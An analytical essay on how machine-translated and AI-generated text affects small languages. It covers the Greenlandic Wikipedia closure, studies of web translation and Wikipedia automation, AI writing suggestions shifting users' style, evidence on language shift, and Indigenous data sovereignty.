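Wikimedia's Language Committee, which approves new editions, agreed on 12 September 2025 to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. In its decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee noted that Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. The edition had hardly grown in five years, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translation, at first with experimental Greenlandic tools and later with tools such as Google Translate,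 had often produced nonsense. The committee thought this could harm the language. It also mentioned a seemingly negative attitude towards the project in Greenland. Any remaining articles were to go to the Incubator, a site where volunteers develop new editions.

This is strong evidence that people who don't speak a language can fill its Wikipedia with bad text. It is much weaker evidence of a complete loop, because neither the committee nor Zeba shows that a machine translator learned its mistakes from the Greenlandic Wikipedia. A simpler explanation for poor Greenlandic translation is that developers had little text to train on. In its decision, the committee also gave as much weight to the missing community as to machine translation. The edition might have survived the same translators if it had had a dozen active Greenlandic editors.

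Wikipedia editions rarely close. In March 2026, Wikipedia listed 361 editions, of which 16 had closed. The other 345 aren't necessarily in good condition, because an edition can stay open for years if nobody who reads the language is there to complain.

### How common is the problem on Wikipedia?

Judah also reported volunteers' estimates that between 40% and 60% of the articles in four African-language editions were uncorrected machine translations. For the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, the magazine did its own analysis and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine-translated text. The volunteers' figures are informed guesses. The Inuktitut figure leaves out the shortest pages and may include pages where only one passage was machine-translated.

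Edit histories provide a more systematic measure. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a comparison of how Wikipedia's editions cover the same concepts, checked 889 articles for signs of automation. An article counted if its author had used Wikipedia's Content Translation tool, if the account that created it had a name ending in "bot", or if such accounts made up more than half of its recent editors. By these criteria, 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%) were automated, compared with 15% in Hindi and 7% or less in most European languages. The criteria don't measure the quality of the Swahili. Editors are supposed to correct a translation before they publish it, and bots often tidy up articles that people wrote. The check would also miss text copied from a machine translator on another website, as happened in Greenlandic.

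Bots can also write articles without translating anything, usually by putting names and numbers into a fixed template. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's independent newspaper, reviewed a 2021 study of several European minority-language editions. The Low German edition grew from 27,342 articles in January 2018 to 85,467 in March 2021, while its active users increased only from 52 to 70. Bots had written more than half of the articles in every edition studied except Ladin. The study's author worried that so many short, empty entries would make these languages look second-rate. He considered his results preliminary, and the Signpost warned that the study's publisher has a reputation for printing almost anything.

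Templated text and bad machine translation cause different problems for developers. Repeating a template 10,000 times adds almost nothing new to a model's training data, even if a fluent speaker wrote it and it is correct. Bad machine translation may add thousands of different sentences, all of them misleading.

Software that detects AI-written text can't settle how much text is machine-written. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes a contributor to the Italian edition who had created 57 articles that one detector flagged as AI-generated and another did not. The contributor had translated them from the French Wikipedia, which is a common and accepted practice. The study also points out that an AI-written article in one language can spread when people translate it into others.

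A small edition can still develop a real community. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the edition in Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, gained official status in January 2026 after 16 years in the Incubator. It had been inactive for much of that time, until a local group revived it by recruiting and training contributors. Greenlandic has far more speakers and is an official language, but that was not enough to produce a working encyclopedia.

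### How much of the web comes from machine translation?

Thompson and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tried to estimate this by looking for sentences that appear in many languages. They started from an existing collection of sentence pairs that a program had matched across languages in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They then grouped pairs that shared a sentence. If the English "hello" was paired with the Spanish *hola* and the Portuguese *olá*, all three went into one group. The groups contained 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages.

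They reasoned that a person rarely translates a page into eight languages, whereas a machine can do so at almost no cost. To check, they used a program that estimates translation quality without needing a correct answer to compare with. They ran it on a million sentence pairs for each of eight combinations of languages:

| Languages in the group | Share of translated sentences | Average quality score | Average length of English sentence |
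|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 characters |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 characters |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 characters |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 characters |

In all eight combinations, quality fell as the number of languages rose. Sentences in large groups were also shorter, which could have affected the scores, but the difference remained when Thompson and colleagues compared sentences of similar length.

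In the ten languages with the least text, the average sentence belonged to a group of translations spanning 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten languages with the most text. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced most of the translated text in the smaller languages and a large part of all web text in those languages.

The translated material was often poor even before translation. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic and put 40% of those that appeared in the most languages under "conversation and opinion", compared with 23% of those that appeared in only two. Most of the "conversation and opinion" sentences they looked up came from articles that needed no expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners. The researchers suspect that website owners produced such articles in English to earn money from advertising, then had machines translate them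 into as many languages as possible. If so, much of the text available to train a model in a small language would be translated articles on subjects like boat ownership and self-improvement, and little of it would be written by people who speak the language.

The table implies that 57% of the translated sentences belonged to groups of three or more languages. On the web as a whole, only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation. Thompson and colleagues could calculate the share of all sentences that had a translation for only the 54 largest of their 90 languages. For the 36 smallest, which raise the most concern, they knew how much translated text there was but not how much untranslated text.

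The evidence that machines translated the text is also indirect. All eight combinations in the quality test involved large languages: English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Some publishers also pay people to translate the same text into many languages. Religious sentences, which may include such text, made up 3.4% of the smallest groups and 5.4% of the largest. But a different kind of evidence supports the main conclusion. Another group of researchers told the Amazon team that when they removed pages made with common translation plug-ins, they lost most of their collected translations in small languages.

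The web pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, so the study can't show what chatbots have added. It covers only languages for which machine translation was generally available. Thompson and colleagues didn't expect the same pattern in languages without it, and many more languages have it now. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*, Wikimedia's translation service, MinT, covers over 200 languages, including more than 70 that no other service supports.

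### When Google Translate came to Wikipedia

The evidence so far concerns how much machine-written text exists. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) measured what changed when Wikipedia editors got better machine translation. Wikipedia's Content Translation tool displays an article beside a machine-translated draft, which an editor corrects and publishes. In January 2019, Wikimedia added Google Translate, which was more accurate than the tool's earlier translation programs and covered more languages.

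This created a natural experiment, because Google supported some languages and not others for reasons unrelated to Wikipedia. Zhu and Walker followed 132 editions from January 2017 to December 2020. Google Translate became available for 78 of them in January 2019 and for 12 more by August 2020. The remaining 42 served as a comparison group. The basic calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is:

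effect = (change in supported editions) − (change in unsupported editions)

As an invented example, suppose that translated articles per month rose from 80 to 170 in supported editions and from 20 to 30 in unsupported ones. The supported editions gained 90, but they might have gained 10 anyway, as the unsupported ones did, so the estimated effect is 80. This estimate works only if both groups would have changed by similar amounts without Google Translate. Zhu and Walker used a more flexible version that estimates what each supported edition would have done without Google Translate. They found that the two groups had followed similar trends before 2019, and they found no effect when they pretended the change had come six months earlier.

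Google Translate raised the number of translated articles by an average of 71 per edition per month. In the last six months of the study, it raised the number by 119, a 139% increase over the earlier average of 85. The share of articles that editors translated without any machine help soon fell from about 20% to below 10%.

Quality did not fall on either of the study's measures. Editors later deleted a smaller proportion of the translated articles than before, and a score based on features such as references, sections and length rose slightly. The new articles each drew 80 to 90 views a month, about as many as older translations and well above a typical Wikipedia article. Editors also used the tool selectively. Of the biographies they translated, 37% were about women, compared with only 18% of the biographies on the English Wikipedia.

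These results are evidence that machine translation does not inevitably fill an encyclopedia with junk, since the average translated article was apparently no worse and people read it. But neither measure of quality involves reading the text, so a page of fluent-looking nonsense with ten references and five headings would score well. 404 Media has since reported that some AI-translated Wikipedia articles contained unsourced sentences or cited the wrong sources, and replacing a correct reference with an irrelevant one would not change the number of references.

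Deletion rates are informative only if somebody is there to delete bad articles. Before Wehr arrived, a low deletion rate on the Greenlandic Wikipedia would have meant that nobody was checking. Zhu and Walker also pooled all languages because the rate fluctuates too much in small editions, so their result mainly reflects the large ones. They left out editions with fewer than 20 translations and those with sudden surges that suggested bots or organised campaigns. These choices are sensible for measuring the effect of Google Translate, but they exclude some of the editions most likely to have the problem Judah described.

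The benefits were very uneven. Zhu and Walker ranked the editions by number of articles, active editors and readers. The top tenth gained three to four times as much as editions in the middle, and more than ten times as much as the smallest. The large editions gained more even in proportion to their size. Differences in the quality of Google's translations didn't explain this, so Zhu and Walker attribute it mostly to the number of editors, since many editors can check and improve far more drafts than a few can.

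The tool evidently did not flood the smallest editions, which limits the cause for alarm. But the editions with the fewest people to correct machine translations gained the least from the version of the technology that includes correction, and they remained open to uncorrected text. Some small editions already depended heavily on translation. In Lao, Punjabi and Hakka Chinese, translated articles made up between 15% and 20% of the encyclopedia before Google Translate arrived.

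English also became more dominant as a source language, rising from 68% of translations before the change to 81% afterwards, although the translations went into a wider range of languages. An accurate translation from English may still give an American or British view of its subject. Readers of the smaller language gain an article they didn't have, but the encyclopedia becomes a little less their own. Zhu and Walker leave to future research whether this makes the editions more alike in outlook.

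Few other studies could fill the gap. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automatically writing Wikipedia articles, found that only 12 of the studies it sampled covered a language other than English, and only three of those covered more than two languages.

### Do models get worse?

Tatariya and colleagues came closest to testing this. They cleaned every non-English edition of Wikipedia using filters that developers normally apply to messy web pages, then compared models trained on the cleaned and uncleaned text.

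One filter removed writing in the wrong script. The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, for example, was mostly a copy of the English one. Another removed articles with identical text. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles this way, many of which contained nothing but the word for "reference". A third looked for articles that were nearly the same, using an estimate of the overlap between any two of them, A and B:

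overlap = items that occur in both A and B / items that occur in either

Filtering out articles with an overlap above 0.85 removed 28% of all non-English articles, including 80% of the 6.1 million in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and 47% of those in Swedish. In Pangasinan, another Philippine language, the entries on Central Visayas, Ilocos and Central Luzon consisted of the same few sentences with different names and figures.

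Models trained on the cleaned text mostly performed as well as or better than models trained on all the text. The gains were largest for the editions with the most text to remove. Much of the automated text in these editions therefore did not help training, and some of it was harmful.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate machine translation. The filters catch repetition and foreign scripts, so they would also remove good text that happened to be repetitive. They would miss a unique article full of invented Greenlandic words in the right alphabet, so passing the filters doesn't prove that text is good. Tatariya and colleagues put 113 of the languages with the least data in their top group for quality, and infer that dedicated volunteers look after those editions. That may be true of many of them, but an edition with varied, uncorrected machine translations could also reach the top group.

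People who know a language have found problems that such filters miss. Tatariya and colleagues cite a 2020 study which observed that the Yoruba and Twi Wikipedias seemed to be written by non-native speakers and lacked the accent marks that readers need. In another study, speakers of creole languages often couldn't understand sentences from the Wikipedias in their languages.

Machine-written text doesn't always make a model worse. Developers of translation systems often produce it on purpose, by machine-translating sentences that people wrote in a small language into English. They then train the system to translate the English back into the small language. The English input may be clumsy, but the system learns to imitate sentences that people wrote. No Language Left Behind, Meta's translation project, relied on this technique. On the web pages that worry Thompson and colleagues, the small-language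 text is itself the machine translation, so a model learning the language from it would imitate the machine's mistakes.

To test the loop directly, researchers could train several generations of a model for one small language, each on a fixed amount of human text plus the previous generation's output, and have fluent speakers rate the results. Thompson and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that doesn't require this test. Developers could treat a sentence's appearance in many languages as a sign that it may be machine-translated, and leave it out of the training data.

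### Phrasebooks that nobody checked

Bad text can also mislead people directly. Judah reported that error-filled, AI-generated books for learners of small languages, including Inuktitut, Cree and Manx, were for sale on Amazon. Richard Compton, a linguist who works on Inuktitut, looked at a supposed introductory phrasebook and judged it to be nonsense.

A learner of French who bought such a book would soon notice that it disagreed with other books, websites and French speakers, but someone learning Manx alone at home might have nothing to compare it with. The risk is greatest for communities that are relearning a language from written records because no fluent speakers remain. A convincing fake could lead them to adopt words that nobody ever used.

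These cases show that the books exist and that at least one was worthless to a learner. It is unknown how many people have bought them or what mistakes those buyers learned. A simple study could give one group of beginners an AI-written phrasebook and another a reliable one, then have fluent speakers judge what each group had learned. The researchers should tell the first group afterwards that AI wrote their phrasebook.

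### From bad pages to spoken Greenlandic

Zeba goes further than the Language Committee and argues that the loop undermines the use and survival of Greenlandic, but he gives no measurements of how people speak or which language they choose. He also describes much stronger pressures. Danish is the main teaching language in upper secondary school, and administrative jobs in Greenland effectively require it, while employers often only recommend Greenlandic.

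The Greenlandic Wikipedia also seems unlikely to have had much effect on speech. Hardly anyone in Greenland wrote for it, and the lack of local interest that allowed the nonsense to accumulate probably limited its influence on speakers too. A child who hears Greenlandic every day won't stop understanding it because a web page contains invented words.

Bad pages could still do harm indirectly. If they made translation tools and chatbots worse in Greenlandic, people might use those tools in Danish or English instead. Zeba's argument is more plausible in this form, but it needs both steps to be true, and the Wikipedia evidence can't establish that the pages made the tools worse or that people respond to bad tools by changing languages.

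## Do people write differently, or give up their language, because of these systems?

Experiments with Indian, American and Japanese participants show fairly clearly that AI suggestions change how people write, at least while they are using them. The evidence that AI makes people give up a language is much weaker. A change in writing style isn't evidence of language loss, since someone can write blander emails in English and still speak Hindi.

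### Indian essays with American suggestions

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The others wrote without help.

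In a study where Indian and American participants wrote essays with suggestions from GPT-4o, the model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Indian participants often ignored these and typed their own choice. But they accepted many later suggestions, and AI supplied 53% of the text in their essays, compared with 42% in the Americans' essays.

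Agarwal and colleagues measured how alike the two countries' essays were by taking the cosine similarity of their embeddings. They also trained a simple program to predict which country a writer came from.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Country guessed correctly, all essays | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Country guessed correctly, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

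The rise in similarity was 0.44 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The result for emails is more striking, because the program lost most of its ability to tell Indian emails from the others when the writers used AI. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the AI-assisted emails.

The researchers compared each group's AI-assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones to see which group was moving towards the other. AI brought Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American essays 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries. The Indian participants' vocabulary, which was less varied than the Americans' without AI, was about equally varied with it.

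Some of the essays written with AI described Indian traditions and food in more general terms than those written without it. One Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, writing with AI, described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and a time of "happiness and warmth". An essay on biryani written without AI mentioned the Malabar style of cooking and date chutney as an accompaniment, while one written with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

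Agarwal and colleagues interpret such phrases as an outsider's view of Indian culture. But the contrast between the AI-assisted and unaided essays is less clear than they suggest. The AI-assisted Diwali essay still mentions lamps and fireworks, and the AI-assisted biryani essay names the Hyderabadi version. The unaided biryani essay also calls nutmeg an "exotic" ingredient. Different people wrote the assisted and unaided essays, so nobody knows what the AI users would have written alone.

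The study also treated almost 7,000 pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. There is little evidence that AI changed what people chose to write about. Three of the 36 Indian participants with AI picked sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without it, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The share who chose Christmas was about the same in both groups.

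Indians finished 35% faster with AI and Americans 30% faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that AI made Americans more efficient than Indians is true only when the gain is measured per accepted suggestion.

### Emails to the boss in Tokyo and Texas

Everyone in that experiment wrote in English, which was a second language for most of the Indians. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write in their native languages. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor, such as a request for leave at short notice. They wrote the first without AI. For each of the other two, they received a complete AI draft that they could edit or ignore. One draft was direct, and the other was full of apologies and polite hedges.

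The researchers counted signs of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. Without AI, Japanese emails contained significantly more of them. The table shows how much each group's count changed when it used the drafts:

| Participants | Direct draft | Apologetic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups' writing shifted much more when the draft clashed with their usual style. Sakai and colleagues conclude that AI's influence extends beyond Western models changing how non-Western people write, since an apologetic draft led Americans to write apologetically.

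This result is partly to be expected. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the emails were bound to have its style. A draft that differs more from what someone would have written also leaves more room for change. The important finding is that people kept so much of a draft that didn't sound like them. The Japanese participants did edit the direct draft slightly more than the apologetic one, perhaps because bluntness towards a superior is riskier in Japan.

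The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary use. Sakai and colleagues picked the most and least apologetic drafts that three current models produced. They also excluded anyone who did not ask for both drafts, which ruled out more than a third of the Americans but hardly any of the Japanese. The models also already adapted somewhat to the language of the request, using 10.5 polite or indirect expressions per 100 words when prompted in Japanese, compared with 7.8 when prompted in English.

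### Does everyone start to write alike?

In both studies, people adopted the style of the text a model offered them. Sakai and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gao and others, which again found that Indians accepted suggestions more often than Americans. People in that study relied less on suggestions after reading a short overview of the AI's biases.

Research on whether AI makes writing more alike in general is more mixed. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays in five conditions. AI improved their quality and made them more alike in some respects but more varied in others, including the range of perspectives they covered. Giving the same model more specific instructions changed its effect on depth of argument from less variety to more. The study did not observe students working with AI over several turns, and its automated scoring had not yet been checked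 against human experts. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment on another possible remedy, giving writers two assistants with different roles instead of one generalist.

None of this shows that people keep writing differently after they stop using the assistant. Sakai and colleagues measured a single session and recommend following people's unaided writing before, during and after a period of AI use. They suggest that the effect could spread if people who receive AI-drafted emails gradually adjust their expectations. This is plausible because people pick up conventions from their correspondents, but it remains a hypothesis.

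### How a language could lose ground to a chatbot

A language in decline often disappears from one area of life at a time. Linguists call these areas, such as home, school or work, "domains". The worry is that bilingual people will get used to using the dominant language with AI tools because they find that the tools work better in it. As they do more of their work and leisure through these tools, they will have fewer uses for the minority language, and children may conclude that it is not worth learning.

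In *(How) Can Small Languages Survive?*, an Icelandic linguist argued that voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which did not understand Icelandic, would require people to speak a foreign language in their own homes. By contrast, speakers of Irish or Basque are used to switching languages when they leave home.

Whether a chatbot takes anything away from a language depends on what people would otherwise have been doing. For one person:

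change in minority-language use = exchanges with the chatbot in that language − exchanges in that language that the chatbot replaced

If a survey found that 80% of Welsh speakers' chatbot use was in English, that alone wouldn't show whether chatbots were displacing Welsh, because the effect depends on what the chatbot use replaced. As an invented example, suppose a Welsh speaker has ten exchanges a day with a chatbot, two of them in Welsh. If these replace ten web searches in English, the speaker uses Welsh two more times a day. If they replace ten questions to colleagues, six of which would have been in Welsh, the speaker uses it four fewer times.

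### Kornai's "digital language death"

The idea that technology could leave most languages behind predates chatbots. In *Digital Language Death*, Kornai (2013) started from three signs that a language is dying: it loses functions such as commerce, it loses prestige among the young, and eventually some speakers know only a simplified form of it. He looked for the same signs online. Using data on more than 8,000 languages, including the size of their web presence, software support and Wikipedia editions, he trained a program to sort them into four classes, from "thriving" to "still". He concluded that less than 5% of languages could still become a regular means of digital communication. In a later summary, *digital language vitality*, his group, SZTAKI HLT, counted about 200 vital languages and perhaps another 200 on the borderline.

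Norwegian has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Kornai cites an estimate of seven Bokmål users for every Nynorsk user, but the text he collected from Norwegian websites contained 1,620 million words of Bokmål and only 26 million of Nynorsk, a ratio of 62 to 1. Nynorsk had official support, and its users had computers and good internet connections, so poverty or lack of access can't explain the gap. Kornai thinks Norwegians chose to use only Bokmål online.

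This is evidence that a variety can lose a domain even with considerable institutional support, but not that people stopped speaking it, because Bokmål and Nynorsk are ways of writing. Kornai's title is also easy to misread. By "digital death" he means that a community doesn't communicate online in its language, which can be true even when every child in a village speaks it. He left out mobile phone use for lack of data, and his method relied on public text, so it would have missed private voice messages in an oral vernacular.

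His rule of "No wikipedia, no ascent" has also proved a poor guide to a language's vitality. People use Greenlandic every day, although its Wikipedia edition attracted almost no Greenlandic contributors.

### Which language do bilinguals use with chatbots?

Good data on this question are hard to find. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* reports, from OpenAI's figures, that more than half of active users on consumer plans now mainly use a language other than English. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots push everybody into English. But the most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, and a Catalan speaker who uses Spanish with ChatGPT would count as a non-English user. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (Ivanova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 301 writers who regularly used AI, and who together used it in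 more than 25 languages. The survey would have missed people who avoided AI because it was poor in their language.

Search figures for smaller languages can also be unreliable. According to the trade publication Search Engine Land, Google's tool for estimating how often people search for a term shows almost no searches for words that Catalan speakers look up daily, or mixes the Catalan figures with Spanish ones.

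Surveys of conversations between people at least suggest what to look for. Ara's *Only 13% of Catalan speakers maintain Catalan* reports on a 2023 survey which found that only 13% of people who can speak Catalan stick to it when they start a conversation in Catalan and get a reply in Spanish. Even among regular Catalan speakers, only 25% do. Bilinguals who start in Spanish also switch, with 74% changing to Catalan if the other person answers in it.

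If people treat chatbots the same way, most conversations begun in Catalan would switch to Spanish when the assistant answered in Spanish, and some begun in Spanish might switch to Catalan when it answered in Catalan. But much of the switching between people probably comes from politeness or uncertainty about what a stranger understands, and neither is a good reason to change languages for a machine. Researchers would need to observe which language bilinguals use with chatbots.

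### Schools, families and television

Public figures have been more confident than the evidence allows. Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, has urged Icelandic speakers to do more to protect their language. Her remarks in China Daily are mostly about older technology, such as social media, where she says young people are "absolutely surrounded by material in English". Islands Business' *Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) help or hinder the survival of minority languages* (2026) says that "AI imperils languages", but the causes it lists are mainly work, migration, schooling and political suppression. Both articles offer opinions, and neither reports a measurement of AI's effect.

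Earlier media drew similar warnings. The linguist Michael Krauss, whom Kornai quotes, called television a "cultural nerve gas". Iceland is a useful test of how much damage English-language media do, because its young people have been so exposed to them. Friðriksson and Angantýsson (2024), in *Icelandic-English code-switching among young people on social media*, analysed secondary school students' Facebook posts and messages and were surprised to find that only 3% of the words were English. The study doesn't count the hours the students spent watching or playing in English, but English had evidently not taken over what they wrote to each other.

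*The influence of English on the language proficiency of youth* compared Icelandic teenagers who spoke Icelandic as a first language with others who spoke it as a second. The first-language speakers had strong Icelandic, while the second-language speakers were below the level expected for their age in all their languages. Both groups had similar English, so knowing English can't explain the difference. Iceland's government also points to migration in its report *Íslenska aðferðin*, which mentions a growing number of residents with another mother tongue as well as children's immersion in English through digital media and games.

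Comparing Ireland with Wales makes it harder still to blame technology alone. The Journal, an Irish news site, reports that 40% of people in Ireland say they can speak Irish, while 20% in Wales say they can speak Welsh. Yet less than 2% of people in Ireland speak Irish daily outside education, while about 10% of adults over 25 in Wales say they use Welsh every day. The Welsh figure comes from face-to-face interviews and is probably too high, but the gap is wide. People in both countries have the same English-language television, websites and chatbots. The Journal attributes the decline of Irish to the prestige of English since the 16th century, mass emigration and schooling in English.

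*The use of Welsh among children and young people*, research by the Welsh Language Commissioner's office, found that use of Welsh was much higher among those who had learned it at home or attended Welsh-medium schools. The same children may be more likely to use Welsh with a chatbot. If so, simply comparing Welsh-language chatbot users with other children would make the chatbot appear responsible for what parents and teachers had done.

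AI could still add to these pressures. Unlike television, it can hold a conversation, so it could replace talking with people as well as listening to them. But chatbots have been widely available only since late 2022, and language shift usually takes a generation or more. None of these studies isolates AI's effect on language shift.

### When a good tool gives a language new uses

The same mechanism could work in a language's favour. If poor tools make people switch to English, good ones should remove a reason to switch, and might give the language uses it never had. Iceland's government worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic partly for this reason (OpenAI, *Government of Iceland*). The Welsh Government had a similar arrangement with OpenAI. It is now giving data and expertise to Cosine, a London company, to improve its Lumen model (Peters, 2026, *Wales is trying to teach AI to speak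 Welsh. Again*). These projects may well improve the tools, but a model that produces better Welsh doesn't necessarily lead people to use the language more.

Learners could also benefit, because they can practise with a chatbot without an audience. Pankakoski (2026), in *From Wales to Finland, minority language speakers still face prejudice*, describes a Welsh learner whose family was speaking Welsh in a Cardiff café when a stranger complained that this was "very rude". Tsvetkova and Stoicheva (2026), in *Multilingualism and AI: Generative AI Tools and Bulgarian Educators' Perceptions and Practices*, interviewed ten educators and researchers, who generally thought that AI helped people learn languages but worried about the dominance of English content. Ten people's impressions can't show how much anyone learned, and learners might practise with chatbots instead of with other people.

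Good machine translation could give people less reason to learn other languages, but also less reason to give up their own. The novelist and interpreter Diego Marani, quoted in Islands Business, predicts that it will make learning languages "superfluous". He considers this a loss, because people would no longer come to understand other cultures through their languages. But many people give up a small language because they need a larger one for work or official business. Greenlanders who could deal with a Danish employer through a reliable translator would feel less pressure to raise their children in Danish. Danes who move to Greenland, though, would have less reason to learn Greenlandic.

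### An experiment on language shift

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning bilingual secondary schools in Wales to three groups. Pupils in the first group would get an assistant with the best available Welsh, set to start and reply in Welsh unless they chose otherwise. The second group would get the same assistant with English as the default, and the third would get no new assistant. The researchers should assign whole schools rather than individual pupils, because pupils who change language will affect which language their friends use.

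For two or three years, pupils would occasionally get phone messages asking whom they had last spoken to and in which language. The assistant's logs would show which language pupils used with it, but the main outcome would be how much Welsh they spoke with other people. The researchers would compare each group's change in Welsh use with the change among pupils who got no new assistant, much as Zhu and Walker used Wikipedia editions that lacked Google Translate as a comparison.

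A relative fall in Welsh use in the English-default group but not the Welsh-default group would be good evidence that the assistant's default language mattered. If pupils in the Welsh-default group used more Welsh with the assistant but no more with their friends, the language would have gained a new domain but not spread to others. A fourth group, given an older model that wrote poor Welsh, could show whether the quality of the Welsh matters separately from the default.

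Even this experiment would measure only habits. To find out whether AI contributes to language shift, researchers would have to follow the pupils until they became parents, and ask which language they spoke to their children.

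## Can communities keep control of their languages and still have the technology?

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has built its own speech recogniser while keeping control of the recordings used to make it. The station needed a large archive, skilled engineers and years of public money, which few communities have. It also controls only its own archive, because no community can prevent developers from training models on whatever is already online in its language.

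### Who owns language data?

Copyright normally protects a particular text or recording, and the rights go to the writer, the publisher or whoever made the recording. It gives a community no rights over the words and stories its members share. If a university recorded an elder in 1970, the elder's community may have no legal say in what happens to the tape.

OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that this included 1,381 hours of Māori, and that Indigenous experts feared that harvesting such data without consent would lead to abuse and distort their cultures. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Willison, 2023) quotes Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, asking who gave OpenAI its Indigenous data,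 and who gave it the right to make something new from them and release the result. The true amount of Māori may be smaller, though the question about permission would remain. OpenAI's paper on Whisper reported that most of its supposed Welsh translation data was English that software had mislabelled, and the same could have happened with Māori.

Marie-Odile Junker, a linguist at Carleton University in Canada, calls this kind of extraction a "gold rush" on Indigenous languages. Her 2024 paper *Data-mining and Extraction* discusses events at the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which publishes online dictionaries of Cree, Innu and related languages. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project has strict rules against unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. Copying leaves a dictionary intact, but its makers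 lose the power to decide who uses their work, and perhaps credit or income. Protecting a dictionary is awkward because learners need easy access to it, and a login that kept out scrapers would also put off some learners.

People may also have agreed to one use of their voices but not to others. Someone who read the New Testament aloud for a church recording probably didn't expect it to be used to train a speech recogniser.

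Another complaint is that companies could build tools from a community's data and then sell them to that community. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) points out that people who uploaded material to Google's services gave the company the right to create derivative works from it, which might include software trained on it and sold through Google's cloud service. The article gives no example of Google doing this with Māori recordings.

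### The case for open data

Advocates of open data argue that anyone can check it, correct it and build on it, and that copies survive if the organisation that collected it closes. Open data is particularly useful for languages with few researchers, who don't have time to negotiate over every file.

Masakhane, a grassroots network of African researchers that began in 2019, works largely in this way. In a 2020 paper, its members described how people without formal training in the field had helped create translation data and benchmarks for more than 30 African languages. The network shared its data, code and results online, so that a student in Lagos could build on work done in Nairobi.

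A company in California can also use openly licensed data to improve a product and, unless the licence forbids commercial use, owes the contributors little more than a credit. In response, some African legal scholars have drafted the Nwulite Obodo licence, which makes data free for users in Africa and other developing countries but requires users elsewhere to give something in return. Other people's rights have also limited the data Masakhane can use. Its early translation work used a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications until the network learned that the publisher's terms did not allow this.

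Te Hiku Media rejects full openness. Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* accepts that public tools and data are important but argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from them. On this view, simply opening an archive mainly helps those who already have engineers and computers.

Masakhane's experience is a partial reply, since many of its members have the skills to use open data and few could have bought it. Te Hiku has also benefited from openness, having built its first speech recogniser with free software from Mozilla and its current one with NVIDIA's open toolkit. Using open software is consistent with keeping control of the community's data, because general software for training a recogniser contains no elder's stories. But a community's control over its data may depend on other people giving away their code.

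### CARE and the UN Declaration

Data sovereignty, in this context, is a people's right to decide how others collect and use data about them, including recordings and texts in their language. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out what this requires in its CARE principles of 2019:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples as a group should gain from the use of the data.
- Authority to control: they should be able to govern the data.
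- Responsibility: people who work with the data should show how this supports the community.
- Ethics: the community's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

CARE supplements the earlier FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset could satisfy all of FAIR even if nobody consulted the speakers. First Nations in Canada have a separate standard, OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). Possession is a stronger demand than consultation, because people who physically hold the files can refuse a request without persuading anyone else to enforce the refusal.

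Inuit partners in Azin and colleagues' project also wanted people to get proper credit, such as an elder who creates a new term in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered Inuit dialect. A model that learned the term from a web page would usually lose the elder's name.

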